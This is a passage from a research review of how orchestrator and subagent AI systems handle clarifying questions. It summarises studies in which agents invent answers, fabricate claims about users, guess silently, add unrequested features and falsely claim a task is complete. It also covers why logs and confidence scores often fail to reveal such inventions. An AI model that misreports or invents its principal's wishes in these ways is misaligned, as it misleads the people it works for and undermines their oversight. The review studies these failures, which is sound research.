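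The labels for unsupported claims are much more common. "Unsupported assumption or guessing" applies to 764 failed debates (23.8%), and a label for weak or fabricated evidence applies to 567 (17.7%). A debate can have both, so the counts can't be added. Both labels describe the content of an invented answer well, but they apply to any claim by any agent, whether or not anyone asked for it. A label for weak oversight, which does concern the agent in charge, applies to 348 debates (10.8%). It includes supervisors that fail to ask the other agents the right follow-up questions, so it too is about asking questions.

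Pitre and colleagues also found that in 11.4% of debates with an unsupported assumption, agents later ignored the result of a tool, such as a calculator or a document search. That was about one and a half times the rate in comparable debates without such an assumption. The theory of confidence laundering predicts something like this, since agents that treat a guess as settled have less reason to check it. But the result is only a correlation, and a weak model might be prone to both errors.

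The taxonomy counts it as a failure when some agents answer "UNKNOWN" and the group never recovers a proper answer, which happened in 739 failed debates (23.0%). This suits benchmark questions, which all have a correct answer, but it would cause problems in a study of clarifying questions. When only the principal can answer a question, "unknown" may be the best available reply.

A third taxonomy covers systems closer to the usual arrangement of an orchestrator with subagents. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined three coding products, Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, in which a main agent decides during the task whether to create subagents. People annotated all 1,062 runs in which the products could use parallel subagents, with a kappa of 0.77. They found 804 coordination failures in 650 runs and sorted them into 28 patterns.

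One pattern is the incomplete brief, in which the main agent leaves a requirement out of a subagent's instructions. It accounts for 23 of the 804 failures (2.9%) and affects at most 23 of the 1,062 runs (2.2%). In one example, Kimi Code had to rebuild a Python package called icecream, and the task required the package to export certain metadata. The main agent didn't pass this requirement on to the subagent responsible, which returned the relevant file unchanged. The finished package still passed every test, and the annotators caught the omission only because they could compare the brief with the original task.

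In another pattern, with five cases, subagents build connected parts without an agreed interface. In a second Kimi Code run, one subagent wrote a function that returned file permissions as a number, while the subagent writing the tests expected text such as "755". If either had been able to ask, the main agent could properly have picked one format for both, because the choice was internal to the code. The existing tests revealed the mismatch, and the main agent had to reconcile the two.

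None of the 28 patterns concerns a subagent's question or the reply to it. The design of the products may be part of the reason. Kimi Code's main agent launches a batch of subagents and waits for all of them to finish, which leaves no obvious moment for answering questions. Codex's main agent can exchange messages with its subagents as they work, so it could invent answers to their questions. One pattern, which accounts for 18 failures, covers unsupported statements by the main agent, but only statements that the task is complete.

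Unlike taxonomies of failed runs, the benchmark AgentHabit classifies how agents behave whether or not they succeed. One of its labels covers silent guessing. Song and colleagues collected 4,644 runs and had a language model label them, after checking that it agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 83.5% of 364 cases. They give the example of a travel plan that silently assumes the traveller has a car. The label would apply even if the traveller did have one, whereas a taxonomy of failed runs could miss the guess.

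This label is the best existing description of an orchestrator inventing an answer, but AgentHabit applies it only to single agents, not to orchestrators replying to subagents.

| Taxonomy | What the researchers counted | Nearest label | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Failures recorded in 1,642 runs | Fail to ask for clarification | 6.8% of failures |
| Pitre and colleagues | 3,211 failed debates | Unsupported assumption or guessing | 764 debates (23.8%) |
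| Li and colleagues, on coding subagents | 804 coordination failures in 1,062 runs | Incomplete brief | 23 failures (2.9%) |
| Song and colleagues | Behaviour in 4,644 runs | Missing information filled in silently | Varies by model |

The four counts have different denominators, so ranking them would be meaningless. None of these taxonomies has a label specifically for an agent that answers another agent's question without support.

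### What a missing label does to the counts

If a taxonomy has no label for a failure, annotators either spread it across similar labels or leave it out. A developer who relies on the counts may then fix the wrong thing. Suppose a system handles 100 ambiguous tasks, and in 60 of them a subagent silently guesses. An annotator records 60 failures to ask. The developer changes the subagents' instructions so that they always ask, but the orchestrator then invents an answer in the same 60 tasks. If the annotator applies the "failure to ask" label only to subagents, the count drops from 60 to 0, even though the human still gets 60 reports based on guesses.

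Labels can also record an effect and leave out its cause. In one of the coding runs, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for processing biological sequences. The main agent assumed that its subagents could run for two hours, gave work to 20 of them and waited for them all. Time ran out before the program was complete, and it passed 92 of 440 tests. Li and colleagues correctly classify this as a timing problem, but the label doesn't record the two-hour assumption, which matters most to anyone studying unsupported premises.

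A missing label may also mean that the failure is rare. If orchestrators invented an answer in 1% of runs, there would be a 22% chance that none of the 150 traces behind MAST contained an example (0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22). Pitre and colleagues tested how many traces it takes to find all their detailed labels. Random samples of 200 contained 92% of them on average, and it took 2,000 to reach 99%. Invented answers will also be rare where subagents seldom ask, or have no means to. (ChatDev does prompt its worker agents to ask for details, a mechanism covered in "Experiments in which an instructing agent answers a worker agent".)

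The taxonomies can't separate these explanations because none of the papers gives the number of questions that subagents asked, so readers can't calculate what share of the questions got invented answers. Ten invented answers in 1,000 runs would be a minor problem if subagents had asked 5,000 questions, and a serious one if they had asked 12.

### Why a trace may not show that an answer was invented

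Adding a label would not be enough, because annotators also need evidence for applying it. They can see "Analyze full year revenue" in a trace, but to call it unsupported, they have to check everywhere the orchestrator could have found support: the whole conversation with the human, the files it opened, its standing instructions and any memory from earlier sessions. If the log omits one of these, a sound answer can look invented.

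The opposite mistake is just as possible. An annotator who finds the word "annual" in a project file may conclude that the orchestrator relied on that file, when the orchestrator never opened it. A loosely matching phrase won't be hard to find in traces of 15,000 lines.

Companies often keep these records private for their commercial products. Cemri and colleagues wanted to include Manus, a general-purpose agent product, and could check whether its finished programs worked, but they left it out of the detailed analysis because they couldn't get full traces.

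An orchestrator's recorded reasoning helps identify an invented answer when it contains an admission, such as a note that the user never gave a reporting period. The lack of an admission proves little, because an orchestrator that always assumes annual reports may have no doubt to record.

Confidence scores are also a weak guide to whether agents are right. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, agents rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In the final round they averaged 93 when the group was right and 89 when it was wrong. Between the first and last rounds, confidence rose about twice as much in the wrong groups as in the right ones. Asking a model about its habits is unreliable too, since Song and colleagues found that models' descriptions of their typical behaviour matched what they mostly did on only about half of the behaviours measured.

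Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by designing the task themselves. If they remove the reporting period from the request and from every file the agents can access, they know in advance that any period the orchestrator states as fact is unsupported, even if it is the one the human wanted.

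## Experiments in which an instructing agent answers a worker agent

No published experiment appears to have counted how often an orchestrator invents an answer, escalates or admits it doesn't know when a subagent asks a question that only the principal can answer. A few experiments are similar, and two systems let one agent answer another's questions during a task.

### Measurements that come close

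In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each user in groups of 4, 8 or 16 a separate AI assistant. The assistants could message one another and had to arrange something together, such as a food order with a spending cap. One user in each group had a particular wish, such as ordering only a side dish. The study counted fabrications, defined as claims about a person that the assistant's available information didn't support. For example, telling the group that Rosa was happy to pay extra would count if nothing the assistant had seen suggested it.

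At least one fabrication occurred in 58% of group runs with Claude Opus 5 and 53% with Claude Sonnet 5. These are shares of runs, and each run contains many messages, so the share of claims that were invented could be much lower. For example, if the assistants made 60 claims about people in each run and invented 1.4% of them, about 57% of runs would contain a fabrication. Claude Opus 5 also judged the runs, and the researchers didn't check its verdicts against human ones. The assistants were peers, and the count includes claims that nobody had asked for.

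The missing information was also usually available. Across four models, the agent that placed the order had been sent the user's wish in 94% to 99% of completed runs, but had the message in its context when it ordered in only 47% to 67%. Reading its messages first would often have been enough, but this would not help with a principal-only question, because no waiting message contains the answer.

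In one simulation from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a front-end agent turns a request into instructions for other agents and may overlook an ambiguity in it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues conclude that agents with fixed roles tend to carry on with their own part instead of asking. Another of their experiments bears on how agents treat an answer. When one agent had a mark of authority, the agents downstream consistently dropped a plan that met the required standards and adopted its position instead. The agent with authority wasn't answering a question, but the result makes it more plausible that subagents defer to whatever an orchestrator tells them.

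### How ChatDev's agents ask for details

ChatDev (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023), one of the systems whose traces went into MAST, writes a program from a short description. It splits the work into design, coding and testing, and then into smaller subtasks. Two agents handle each subtask by talking to each other, with no human in the conversation. One, the instructor, directs the work, and the other, the assistant, proposes solutions. Their prompts give them roles such as programmer, reviewer or tester.

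Qian and colleagues noticed that assistants often went wrong when an instruction was vague. They therefore added a step that they call "communicative dehallucination":

1. The instructor gives an instruction, such as to repair a program that won't run.
2. The assistant reverses the roles and asks for a specific detail, such as the exact name of a software package the program needs.
3. The instructor supplies the detail.
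4. The assistant uses it to write its solution.

In the paper's notation, an ordinary exchange is ⟨I → A, A ⇝ I⟩, where I is the instructor, A is the assistant, a straight arrow is an instruction and a wavy arrow is a response. The new step puts a second exchange inside the first, giving ⟨I → A, ⟨A → I, I ⇝ A⟩, A ⇝ I⟩. The inner exchange can repeat, handling one issue each time. ChatDev uses it when agents complete, review and test code, but not in the design phase, where many questions about what the user wants would naturally come up.

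The instructor is also less able to answer questions than an orchestrator that has talked to the human. The two agents' prompts are mostly symmetrical, and both agents ran on GPT-3.5 in the experiments. The instructor can contribute the perspective of a different role and, during testing, the error messages from running the program. If the user's description leaves out a detail, the instructor has no better source for it than the assistant has.

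When a phase ends, ChatDev passes on only the agreed solution, not the conversation. This keeps the agents' context short but removes the evidence that an agent asked a question. If the instructor made up a detail during code review, the testing agents receive code that contains it. Shi and colleagues' theory of confidence laundering describes the same kind of handoff.

### What happened without the questions

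To measure the value of the mechanism, Qian and colleagues removed it and left the rest of ChatDev in place.

| Measure | Definition | With the mechanism | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Share of programs with no placeholder code | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Executability | Share of programs that compile and run | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Consistency | Similarity between the description and the code | 0.8021 | 0.7983 |
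| Quality | The three measures multiplied together | 0.3953 | 0.3094 |

Without the mechanism, the three scores multiply to 0.315, slightly more than the published 0.3094, but quality falls by about a fifth with either figure. On a logarithmic scale, where the three scores' contributions add up, completeness accounts for roughly three quarters of the fall in that product and consistency for about 2%.

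Better completeness doesn't show that the instructor's answers were right. Completeness goes up when the programmer fills in placeholders, which are gaps in the code such as a function with a name but no working content. Qian and colleagues found that missing functions were the most common issue in code review, at 34.85% of discussions, and they attribute this partly to unclear requirements. Suppose someone asks for a savings calculator without saying how often interest compounds, and the programmer leaves that function empty. The programmer asks the instructor, which replies "monthly", and then fills the gap. Completeness would have gone up just as much if the instructor had said "daily".

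Many placeholders are unfinished work, but the completeness score also penalises those that mark a decision nobody has made. Leaving such a gap visible is closer to replying "unknown" than to making a mistake.

Consistency is the only automatic measure that refers to the user's request. To calculate it, a model turns the description into a list of numbers u, called an embedding, and turns the code into another, v. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

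similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Texts about similar things tend to score highly, so two savings calculators that differ only in how often interest compounds would probably get almost the same score. Even a more sensitive measure couldn't show which version the user wanted by comparing the code with the description, because the description doesn't mention compounding.

The paper's results suggest that the consistency measure is not very sensitive. GPT-Engineer, a single-agent system, produced programs that ran 36% of the time, compared with 88% for ChatDev. But GPT-Engineer scored 0.7887 for consistency and ChatDev scored 0.8021, a difference that was not statistically significant. Removing the questions changed consistency by less than a third of the difference between those scores.

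There was also no user whose wishes could settle the matter. Qian and colleagues used a language model to build their 1,200 software descriptions from existing examples, refining the results under human guidance. Human judges preferred ChatDev's programs to GPT-Engineer's in 90.16% of comparisons, but this result compares whole systems and doesn't isolate the effect of the questions.

The removal test has another limitation. Taking away the questions also takes away extra rounds of conversation, and some of the benefit may come from giving the model another chance to think. A fairer comparison would replace each question with an equally long exchange that supplied no new detail. The size of the effect may also be different for current models, which are much stronger than GPT-3.5. (Cemri and colleagues later tried other changes to ChatDev, which "Tests of ways to prevent invented answers"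 covers.)

### Features nobody requested

Qian and colleagues observed that ChatDev's agents often added features that the requirements didn't explicitly specify, such as a graphical interface or rising difficulty in a game. They describe these features as potentially beneficial, which is reasonable for a quick prototype because the user may welcome the additions.

The additions also commit the user to features they may not want, and these agents didn't consult a user before adding them. A teacher who wants a game for six-year-olds may not want it to get harder, and someone who plans to run a program on a server without a screen can't use a graphical interface. Even a harmless extra adds code that somebody has to maintain.

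The programmer agent built graphical interfaces when its role included a preference for them. When no roles were assigned, the model defaulted to command-line programs. The choice came from the developers' prompt in the first case and the model's habits in the second, rather than from the user. An agent that later asked which interface to build could get a confident answer based on either.

Qian and colleagues acknowledge that agents struggle with vague requests. For example, a loosely described Snake game comes out very basic. They advise writing clear, detailed requirements at the start. This helps when users know which details will matter, but the need for a decision often becomes clear only after work has begun.

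### Subagents that can interrupt their work

*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces POrchestra, a system closer to the arrangement in the revenue example. Its orchestrator gives each subagent a goal, background information, a set of tools and a maximum number of steps. The subagent can contact the orchestrator to submit a finished result, to report that its approach has failed and stop, or to pause and request a revision. Its prompt encourages it to make contact about obstacles it can't overcome alone, including ambiguous tasks and missing tools.

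In a revision request, the subagent must describe its progress, say what should change and give evidence. For web research, it must quote tool output word for word or state that there is none. The orchestrator can then change the goal, the background, the tools or the step limit, and the subagent resumes with its memory intact. In earlier systems such as AOrchestra, the orchestrator had to wait for a subagent to finish and then start another.

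The format requires subagents to include evidence in their messages to the orchestrator. The orchestrator must give a reason for its decision, but it doesn't have to quote a source for what it tells a subagent. In an experiment that removed one part of the subagents' messages at a time, removing the evidence did the most damage. Feng and colleagues explain that the orchestrator then can't judge how reliable a report is. A subagent has the same difficulty judging a reply that has no source.

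The orchestrator also has few ways to consult a person. In web research and software repair, it can assign work, revise it or submit an answer, but it can't ask the human anything. In the simulated office tasks, it can give a subagent a tool for messaging the user, and the instructions allow for cases where the subagent needs a reply before continuing.

### What POrchestra's gains measure

Feng and colleagues tested the system on three benchmarks. The success rates below are for runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the subagent and Gemini-3-Flash as the orchestrator.

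| Benchmark | Tasks in the test | POrchestra | Best competing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 165 research questions | 77.6% | 75.2% |
| GAIA2 | 128 tasks in simulated apps, where events can change the situation | 55.5% | 44.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 software problems | 79.0% | 78.0% |

They report an average relative gain of 9.1% over the strongest competitor across three subagent models, or about 4.6 percentage points. On SWE-bench, the advantage with each model was one problem out of 100. The gains on GAIA2 were larger, at 7 to 11 points, which fits the idea that contact between agents helps most when circumstances change during a task.

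Feng and colleagues also disabled one kind of revision at a time on GAIA2. Success fell by 10.2 points when the orchestrator couldn't change the goal and by 7.8 points when it couldn't add background information. The second figure is the paper's closest measure of how much an orchestrator's answers help. It suggests that they help on balance, but it combines replies based on evidence with replies based on guesses, and the paper doesn't report how many there were of each. Because the figure is a net effect, invented answers could still have caused some tasks to fail.

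These benchmarks also aren't designed to expose invented preferences. A GAIA question has a reference answer that an agent can usually find or calculate, and a software repair has tests to pass.

### Good and bad replies in POrchestra's traces

One published trace shows why subagents should ask. A user wanted to save loft apartments in the postal code with the least property crime. The orchestrator had figures for 18 postal codes and told a subagent to look up the remaining 12 and find the lowest overall, but did not pass on the first 18. The subagent found a low of 12.17, said it couldn't confirm that this was the overall minimum, and asked for the earlier results. The orchestrator could answer properly because it had the data. It supplied the results, including a rate of 3.44, and the task succeeded.

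An orchestrator can also reply usefully without knowing the answer. In another trace, the user wanted a cab booked only if a client confirmed a meeting within three minutes of an email. A message from the client arrived, and the subagent asked whether to read it or stop because time had run out. The orchestrator passed on the user's condition by telling the subagent to check the message and book the cab if the client had confirmed.

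The paper's closest recorded case of an invented answer comes from a web research task. The subagent had to find an article comparing AI writing assistants, and it asked for clues to the official website. The orchestrator suggested a plausible but unverified address based on the words "academic writing". The subagent searched that site and found nothing, then opened it and discovered a service where people write essays for customers. The run timed out without a valid answer, though it might have failed anyway.

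The orchestrator wrote that the official site was "likely" to be the one it named, so this wasn't a pure confabulation. But its next sentence told the subagent to search that site specifically, without allowing for the chance that it was wrong. A more useful reply would have told the subagent to search for the article by title first and treat the address as a fallback. The principal also wasn't the only possible source of the answer, since a web search might have found it.

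### Training an orchestrator on its mistakes

Feng and colleagues used that failed run to train a smaller orchestrator based on Qwen3.5-9B. A grading model first reads a decision by the orchestrator, the information the orchestrator had at the time and what the subagent did next. If these show a mistake the orchestrator could have avoided, the grader writes a hint. In the website case, the hint was not to give out unverified addresses.

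A copy of the orchestrator that can see the hint then acts as a teacher. Training moves the student, which can't see it, towards the teacher's choices by reducing

D_KL(π_student ‖ π_teacher)

This quantity is large when the student gives high probability to actions to which the teacher gives low probability. A separate part of the training reinforces decisions from successful runs. Together, the two parts raised the small orchestrator's success rate from 72.4% to 77.9% on GAIA and from 43.8% to 49.2% on GAIA2. Without the hints, the orchestrator reached 76.1% and 46.1%, so the hints contributed 1.8 and 3.1 percentage points.

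This could teach an orchestrator to stop inventing answers, but only when an invented answer causes visible trouble. The grader is instructed to give no hint if the subagent proceeds as intended and the record shows no problem. The bad web address led to failed searches that were obvious in the record, but an unsupported answer such as "Analyze full year revenue" would lead to calculations that worked, so the record would show no problem.

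Reinforcing successful runs could even make an orchestrator more likely to invent answers. If it guesses a preference correctly and the task succeeds, training reinforces the decision to guess along with everything else in the run. Feng and colleagues don't test for this effect.

### Questions about method and questions about wishes

Both systems work best on questions about how to do something. In one POrchestra trace, a subagent needed Greenland's estimated population for 2020 as Wikipedia gave it on 1 January 2021. After more than 20 search attempts, it asked for access to old versions of the page. The orchestrator gave it a tool for running code and an example of how to query Wikipedia's revision history. The subagent found the figure, 56,081, with its next action. The orchestrator only needed to know how to look up the population, which is the kind of knowledge a language model picks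 up in training.

A model's training can't supply one person's wishes in the same way. Even if the training data contain many annual revenue reports, they can't show which period this human has in mind. Test designers often have another model play the user to answer such questions. "Experiments in which a model answers in place of the user" examines this arrangement.

Wrong answers about method are also easier to catch, because they tend to cause visible errors, like the failed logins in the AppWorld trace. Missing packages were the most frequent error in ChatDev's testing phase, at 45.76%. A program that needs a missing package fails with an error message, while one with the wrong compounding period runs without any.

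A question that seems to be about method can still depend on what the user wants. For example, an orchestrator can normally choose the charting software, but not if the user will maintain the charts and knows only one of the products.

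## Experiments in which a model answers in place of the user

To test whether agents ask good questions, researchers need someone to answer them. Hiring people for thousands of conversations is slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use a stand-in user, a language model that is given a description of what the user wants and replies accordingly.

Eventually, an agent asks about something the description leaves out. For example, if the description calls for a restaurant table for two on Friday, the agent might ask whether the user would rather sit indoors or outdoors. The stand-in can admit that it doesn't know or make up a preference. An orchestrator faces much the same choice when a subagent asks it a question that only the principal can answer. A benchmark's designers know exactly what they told the stand-in, so they can check whether that information supports its answers.

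### A stand-in with permission to improvise

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models as agents that operate a web browser. Of the 74 tasks, 38 involve finding information on live websites, and 36 involve actions such as ordering food or sending an email on copies of real sites. Each task comes in five versions. One is the benchmark's original instruction, and the others are worded as four invented users would ask: an expert, an older adult, a young adult and somebody with a deadline.

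GPT-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model, played all the users. It received the original instruction and, for the four invented users, a profile of 37 attributes such as age, income and patience. The agent saw only the user's messages and could ask up to five questions. A program or a language-model judge then scored the result against the original instruction.

When an agent asked a question that the instruction answered, the stand-in had to answer truthfully. Otherwise, its prompt told it to answer "the way you plausibly would", in keeping with the profile. The prompt therefore encouraged the stand-in to fill gaps with guesses and didn't suggest saying "I don't know".

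Of the agents' 609 questions, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. In 78% of its answers, the model standing in for the user added details that were not in the task. In 9% of its answers, or about 55, the details conflicted with the task.

The 78% figure is not a rate of confabulation in this report's sense, because it compares the answers only with the task, and the stand-in also had a user profile. If the profile describes a user with a low income and the stand-in asks for something cheap, the profile may support that answer even though the task doesn't mention price. Li and colleagues don't separate such answers from pure inventions. Their automated judges also ran on GPT-5.6-terra, the model that wrote the answers, and the human check of the judges' work didn't cover the label behind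 this figure.

The stand-in also contradicted its profile at least once in 11.1% of runs with an invented user. In about half of the contradictions, the profile described an expert who wants every detail, but the stand-in asked for a brief answer.

### Whether invented answers cause failures

Runs in which the stand-in gave a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. The 0.29 must cover only runs in which the agent asked something, because all runs with invented users averaged 0.441. Conflicting answers may have caused the lower scores, but the comparison doesn't prove it.

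Hard tasks could produce both more conflicts and lower scores, even if the conflicts did no harm. Agents ask more often when a task is hard, and each question is another chance of a conflict. On action tasks, they asked questions in 31% of runs where the original request also failed and in 26% where it succeeded. If every answer had an independent 9% chance of conflicting with the task, a run with five questions would have a 38% chance of at least one conflict (1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.38).

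Individual runs make a causal link more plausible. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four invented users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four runs failed. With the original request, the agent didn't ask and the run succeeded. The agent could have found the right year on the site, so giving it no answer would have been better than giving it a wrong one.

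Li and colleagues came closest to a causal test when they reran one agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with the same opening requests and a rule that it had to ask at least one question before acting. On the 36 action tasks with the original, complete instruction, successes fell from 21 to 17. Five tasks went from success to failure, and one went from failure to success. In all five new failures, the agent submitted nothing after following a constraint that was in the stand-in's answer but not in the instruction, such as the wrong year or a demand to confirm by message before hiring somebody.

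The sample is small. If each of the six changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. But the conversations show how the invented constraints led to the failures, so chance is a less convincing explanation than it would be from the split alone.

The rule didn't help with the invented users' requests, where details were missing. The share of runs that included a question rose from 38% to 100%, but the average score went from 0.434 to 0.421, a change that could be due to chance.

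### A stand-in that has to admit ignorance

In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the model playing the user the opposite instruction. Their benchmark uses 432 Chinese civil judgments to test whether models that give legal advice ask for missing facts before they predict a verdict. In one consultation, a traveller who caught dysentery on a group tour asks about a refund but doesn't say whether the tour's meals caused the illness. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash plays the user and answers from a list of facts taken from the judgment.

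The researchers also tested the stand-in. They drew 72 cases, two for each of the 36 types of dispute in the benchmark, and two legal experts wrote three questions for each case. The first asked directly for a fact on the stand-in's list, the second asked for the same fact in everyday language, and the third only mentioned a legal concept. In a fourth test, the researchers removed the fact from the list, along with anything that would let the stand-in infer it, and repeated the direct question. The experts checked that the earlier conversation didn't reveal the answer.

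The stand-in gave one reply in each condition, for a total of 288. The experts reviewed the replies in shuffled order and settled their disagreements by discussion.

| Condition | Suitable reply | Factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question, fact available | 94.4% | 1.4% |
| Everyday wording, fact available | 91.7% | 2.8% |
| Direct question, fact removed | 93.1% | 4.2% |

For a reply to be suitable, the stand-in had to state the fact if it was available and otherwise admit that it didn't know. The "factual error" column covers unsupported claims, contradictions and mix-ups between people or things.

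A stand-in that always said "I don't know" would pass the test in the last row but fail the one in the first. This one did well on both, so its replies depended on whether it had the fact. Out of 72 cases, 93.1% is 67 suitable replies and 4.2% is three errors. With so few cases, the long-run error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 12%.

### Why the two results differ

The studies behind the two headline figures, 78% and 4.2%, differ in almost every respect, so the figures alone don't show that one model invents answers almost constantly and the other hardly ever does.

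| | PersonaCUABench | LexPilot's test with the fact removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model playing the user | GPT-5.6-terra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
| Instruction for missing information | Answer as this person plausibly would | Admit not knowing, and never invent |
| Subject of the questions | Mostly what the user wants or approves | What happened in a dispute |
| Who wrote the questions | The agents under test | Legal experts |
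| What the figure counts | Any detail absent from the task | Unsupported claims, contradictions and mix-ups |

The prompts probably explain much of the gap, since PersonaCUABench's prompt encourages the stand-in to make up preferences and the other prompt forbids guessing. The scoring also widens the gap, because PersonaCUABench counts details that the profile supports.

A model playing a person may also be less likely to reply "I don't know" to a question about wishes than to one about facts. People usually know which year they want to travel, but somebody in a legal dispute may well not know what caused an illness. This would be a problem for orchestrators, because principal-only questions are often about wishes.

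Neither study shows how much each difference contributes. A cleaner test would put the 609 PersonaCUABench questions to the same model twice, once with each instruction, and compare the answers with both the task and the profile. Zhang and colleagues didn't run their stand-in without the ban, so it's unclear whether the ban produced their good result. Their test also doesn't measure how often questions in ordinary consultations go beyond the stand-in's facts, because the researchers created the gaps on purpose.

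### What the bans cover

LexPilot's unusually thorough prompt instructs the stand-in to answer whatever part of a question it can and say that the rest is unclear. The stand-in must not conclude that an event didn't happen just because its facts don't include it, or treat the adviser's assumptions as confirmed. An orchestrator could easily break the last rule. If a subagent asks, "I assume you want the full year?", and the orchestrator just replies "yes", the subagent will take its own guess as an instruction.

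Other bans still let the stand-in invent preferences. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tests agents on 2,620 deliberately vague requests, such as a question about when the "big game" is. The stand-in has a few details to reveal when asked, in this case that the user means a Los Angeles Lakers basketball game in October. Its prompt forbids it to claim that the assistant or a tool supplied a name, number or date that never appeared in the conversation. But it may introduce its own preferences and constraints, so it could make up an answer if the agent asked whether the user cares only about home games.

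Gholami and colleagues add a second safeguard, in which one model call checks each message from the stand-in and another rewrites it if the check finds a problem. In a trial, the system rewrote 536 of 1,272 messages, and the number of defects in those 536 fell from 335 to 197. Human judges preferred the rewritten version in 76 of 120 pairs. The defects were counted using simple rules for detecting faults such as repeated sentences and messages that don't move the task forward, but the count doesn't measure how often the stand-in made something up, either before or after the rewrites.

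A benchmark can also check for the reverse problem, where the stand-in leaves out information it was given. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) splits the user's goal into separate pieces of information and tracks which ones the stand-in has passed on. If the stand-in tries to end the conversation early, the system makes it deliver the rest. Another model then reads the finished conversation and has it run again if anything essential is missing. This keeps agents from being penalized for lacking facts they never received. But a stand-in that delivered every required fact and invented one more could still pass, because the check looks for omissions.

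### What a poor answer does to the final result

Zhang and colleagues also tested clarification that produces true but unhelpful information. Three models predicted verdicts with no questions, after a conversation that recovered the missing facts, and after a conversation of the same length that didn't. In the last condition, the replies contained no unsupported claims but left out what the model needed.

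The models had to predict whether the court supported, partly supported or dismissed each claim. The score is a weighted kappa, a version of the agreement measure used to check MAST's labels:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij O_ij) / (Σ w_ij E_ij)

O_ij is the share of claims for which the model predicted outcome i and the court decided j, and E_ij is the share expected by chance. The weight w_ij is 0 for a correct prediction, ¼ for a one-step error and 1 for confusing "supported" with "dismissed".

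| Condition | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts recovered | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.488 |
| No questions | 0.431 | 0.428 | 0.357 |
| Missing facts not recovered | 0.386 | 0.373 | 0.303 |

All three models did worse after an unhelpful conversation than after none. The extra detail may have made a case look more complete than it was, or it may have distracted the model from the facts that mattered. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The models could also see the missing facts when they wrote their questions, which let them aim for those facts or avoid them. The scores therefore don't measure how often agents ask useless questions on their own.

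In another experiment, the stand-in gave mistaken or incomplete information in reply to the first relevant question, then corrected it in its next message if the conversation lasted that long. In a second version, its first reply was vague but not false, and it gave the full answer if the model asked again. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.518 when the stand-in answered properly the first time, 0.450 when the first answer was mistaken or incomplete, and 0.478 when it was vague. The other two models showed the same pattern with smaller losses.

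This suggests that a false answer can do a subagent more harm than an evasive one, even when a correction follows. But some conversations may have ended before the correction, and the paper doesn't separate those from the rest. An orchestrator's invented answer may never be corrected.

### How stand-ins differ from people

Models that stand in for users would be a poor guide to real conversations if people answered questions very differently. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 stand-in models on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer service for an airline and a shop. The people played the user on 165 tasks, with the same agent.

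For each of several kinds of behaviour, such as expressing uncertainty, they compared the level in the model's messages (M) with the level in people's (H):

similarity = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

If people expressed uncertainty in 20% of their messages and a model did so in 5%, the similarity score would be 40. The researchers averaged such scores within four areas of behaviour. They then combined the four averages with a score for how closely the agent's success rates matched and another for how closely the users' ratings of the agent matched. The best model scored 76.0 out of 100, whereas groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

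Zhou and colleagues found that models standing in for users were too cooperative, gave too much information at the start and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made an error, the stand-ins tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. These habits made the tasks easier, and agents succeeded more often with stand-ins than with people. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating users.

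The lack of uncertainty is the most relevant finding here. An agent that practises with stand-ins may rarely meet a user who says "I'm not sure", so it may get little experience with questions the user can't readily answer. But the study didn't count invented answers. The human participants were also playing roles from written instructions, so when the agent asked about something the instructions left out, they, like the model, had to improvise or admit ignorance. Their replies therefore don't show how people answer questions about their own wishes.

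### How far the comparison with an orchestrator goes

A model standing in for the user has to speak as the user. It can admit that it doesn't know something, but it has nobody to ask, and often nobody in the benchmark knows more than it does. An orchestrator speaks for itself and can often ask the human, so it has less excuse for inventing an answer, although in a fully automated run it may also have nobody to ask.

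Playing a role may also encourage invention. A model that has to sound like a busy retired teacher will naturally fill in details of her life, and PersonaCUABench asks for exactly that. An orchestrator has no character to keep up, so its rate of invention could be lower. On the other hand, LexPilot's stand-in had clear instructions for what to do when it lacked a fact. An orchestrator without such instructions could do worse. (ChatDev's instructor, which answers another agent's questions without access to a user, is closer to an orchestrator in this respect.)

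The two also differ in whose wishes count. When a stand-in invents a preference for outdoor seating, no real diner is affected. In a sense, the fictional user now wants outdoor seating, even if the scoring program still follows the original instruction. An orchestrator's principal already has wishes, and an invented answer can contradict them.

An orchestrator also can't necessarily work out those wishes from what it knows about the person. In a separate test, Li and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra the user's full profile before it began. The model then wrote longer answers for experts and shorter ones for older users, but it didn't get better at completing what they had asked for. Its score fell by 0.027 on information tasks and rose by 0.028 on action tasks, a rise small enough to be chance.

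## Experiments on details that orchestrators add when they delegate

When an orchestrator writes a subagent's brief, it may fill gaps in the human's request with details the human never gave, before anyone asks about them. Users of agent products complain about this kind of rewriting (see "How deployed agent products route questions to people"). *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) measured it under controlled conditions and checked whether the added details were correct.

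### Lists of titles that didn't mention books

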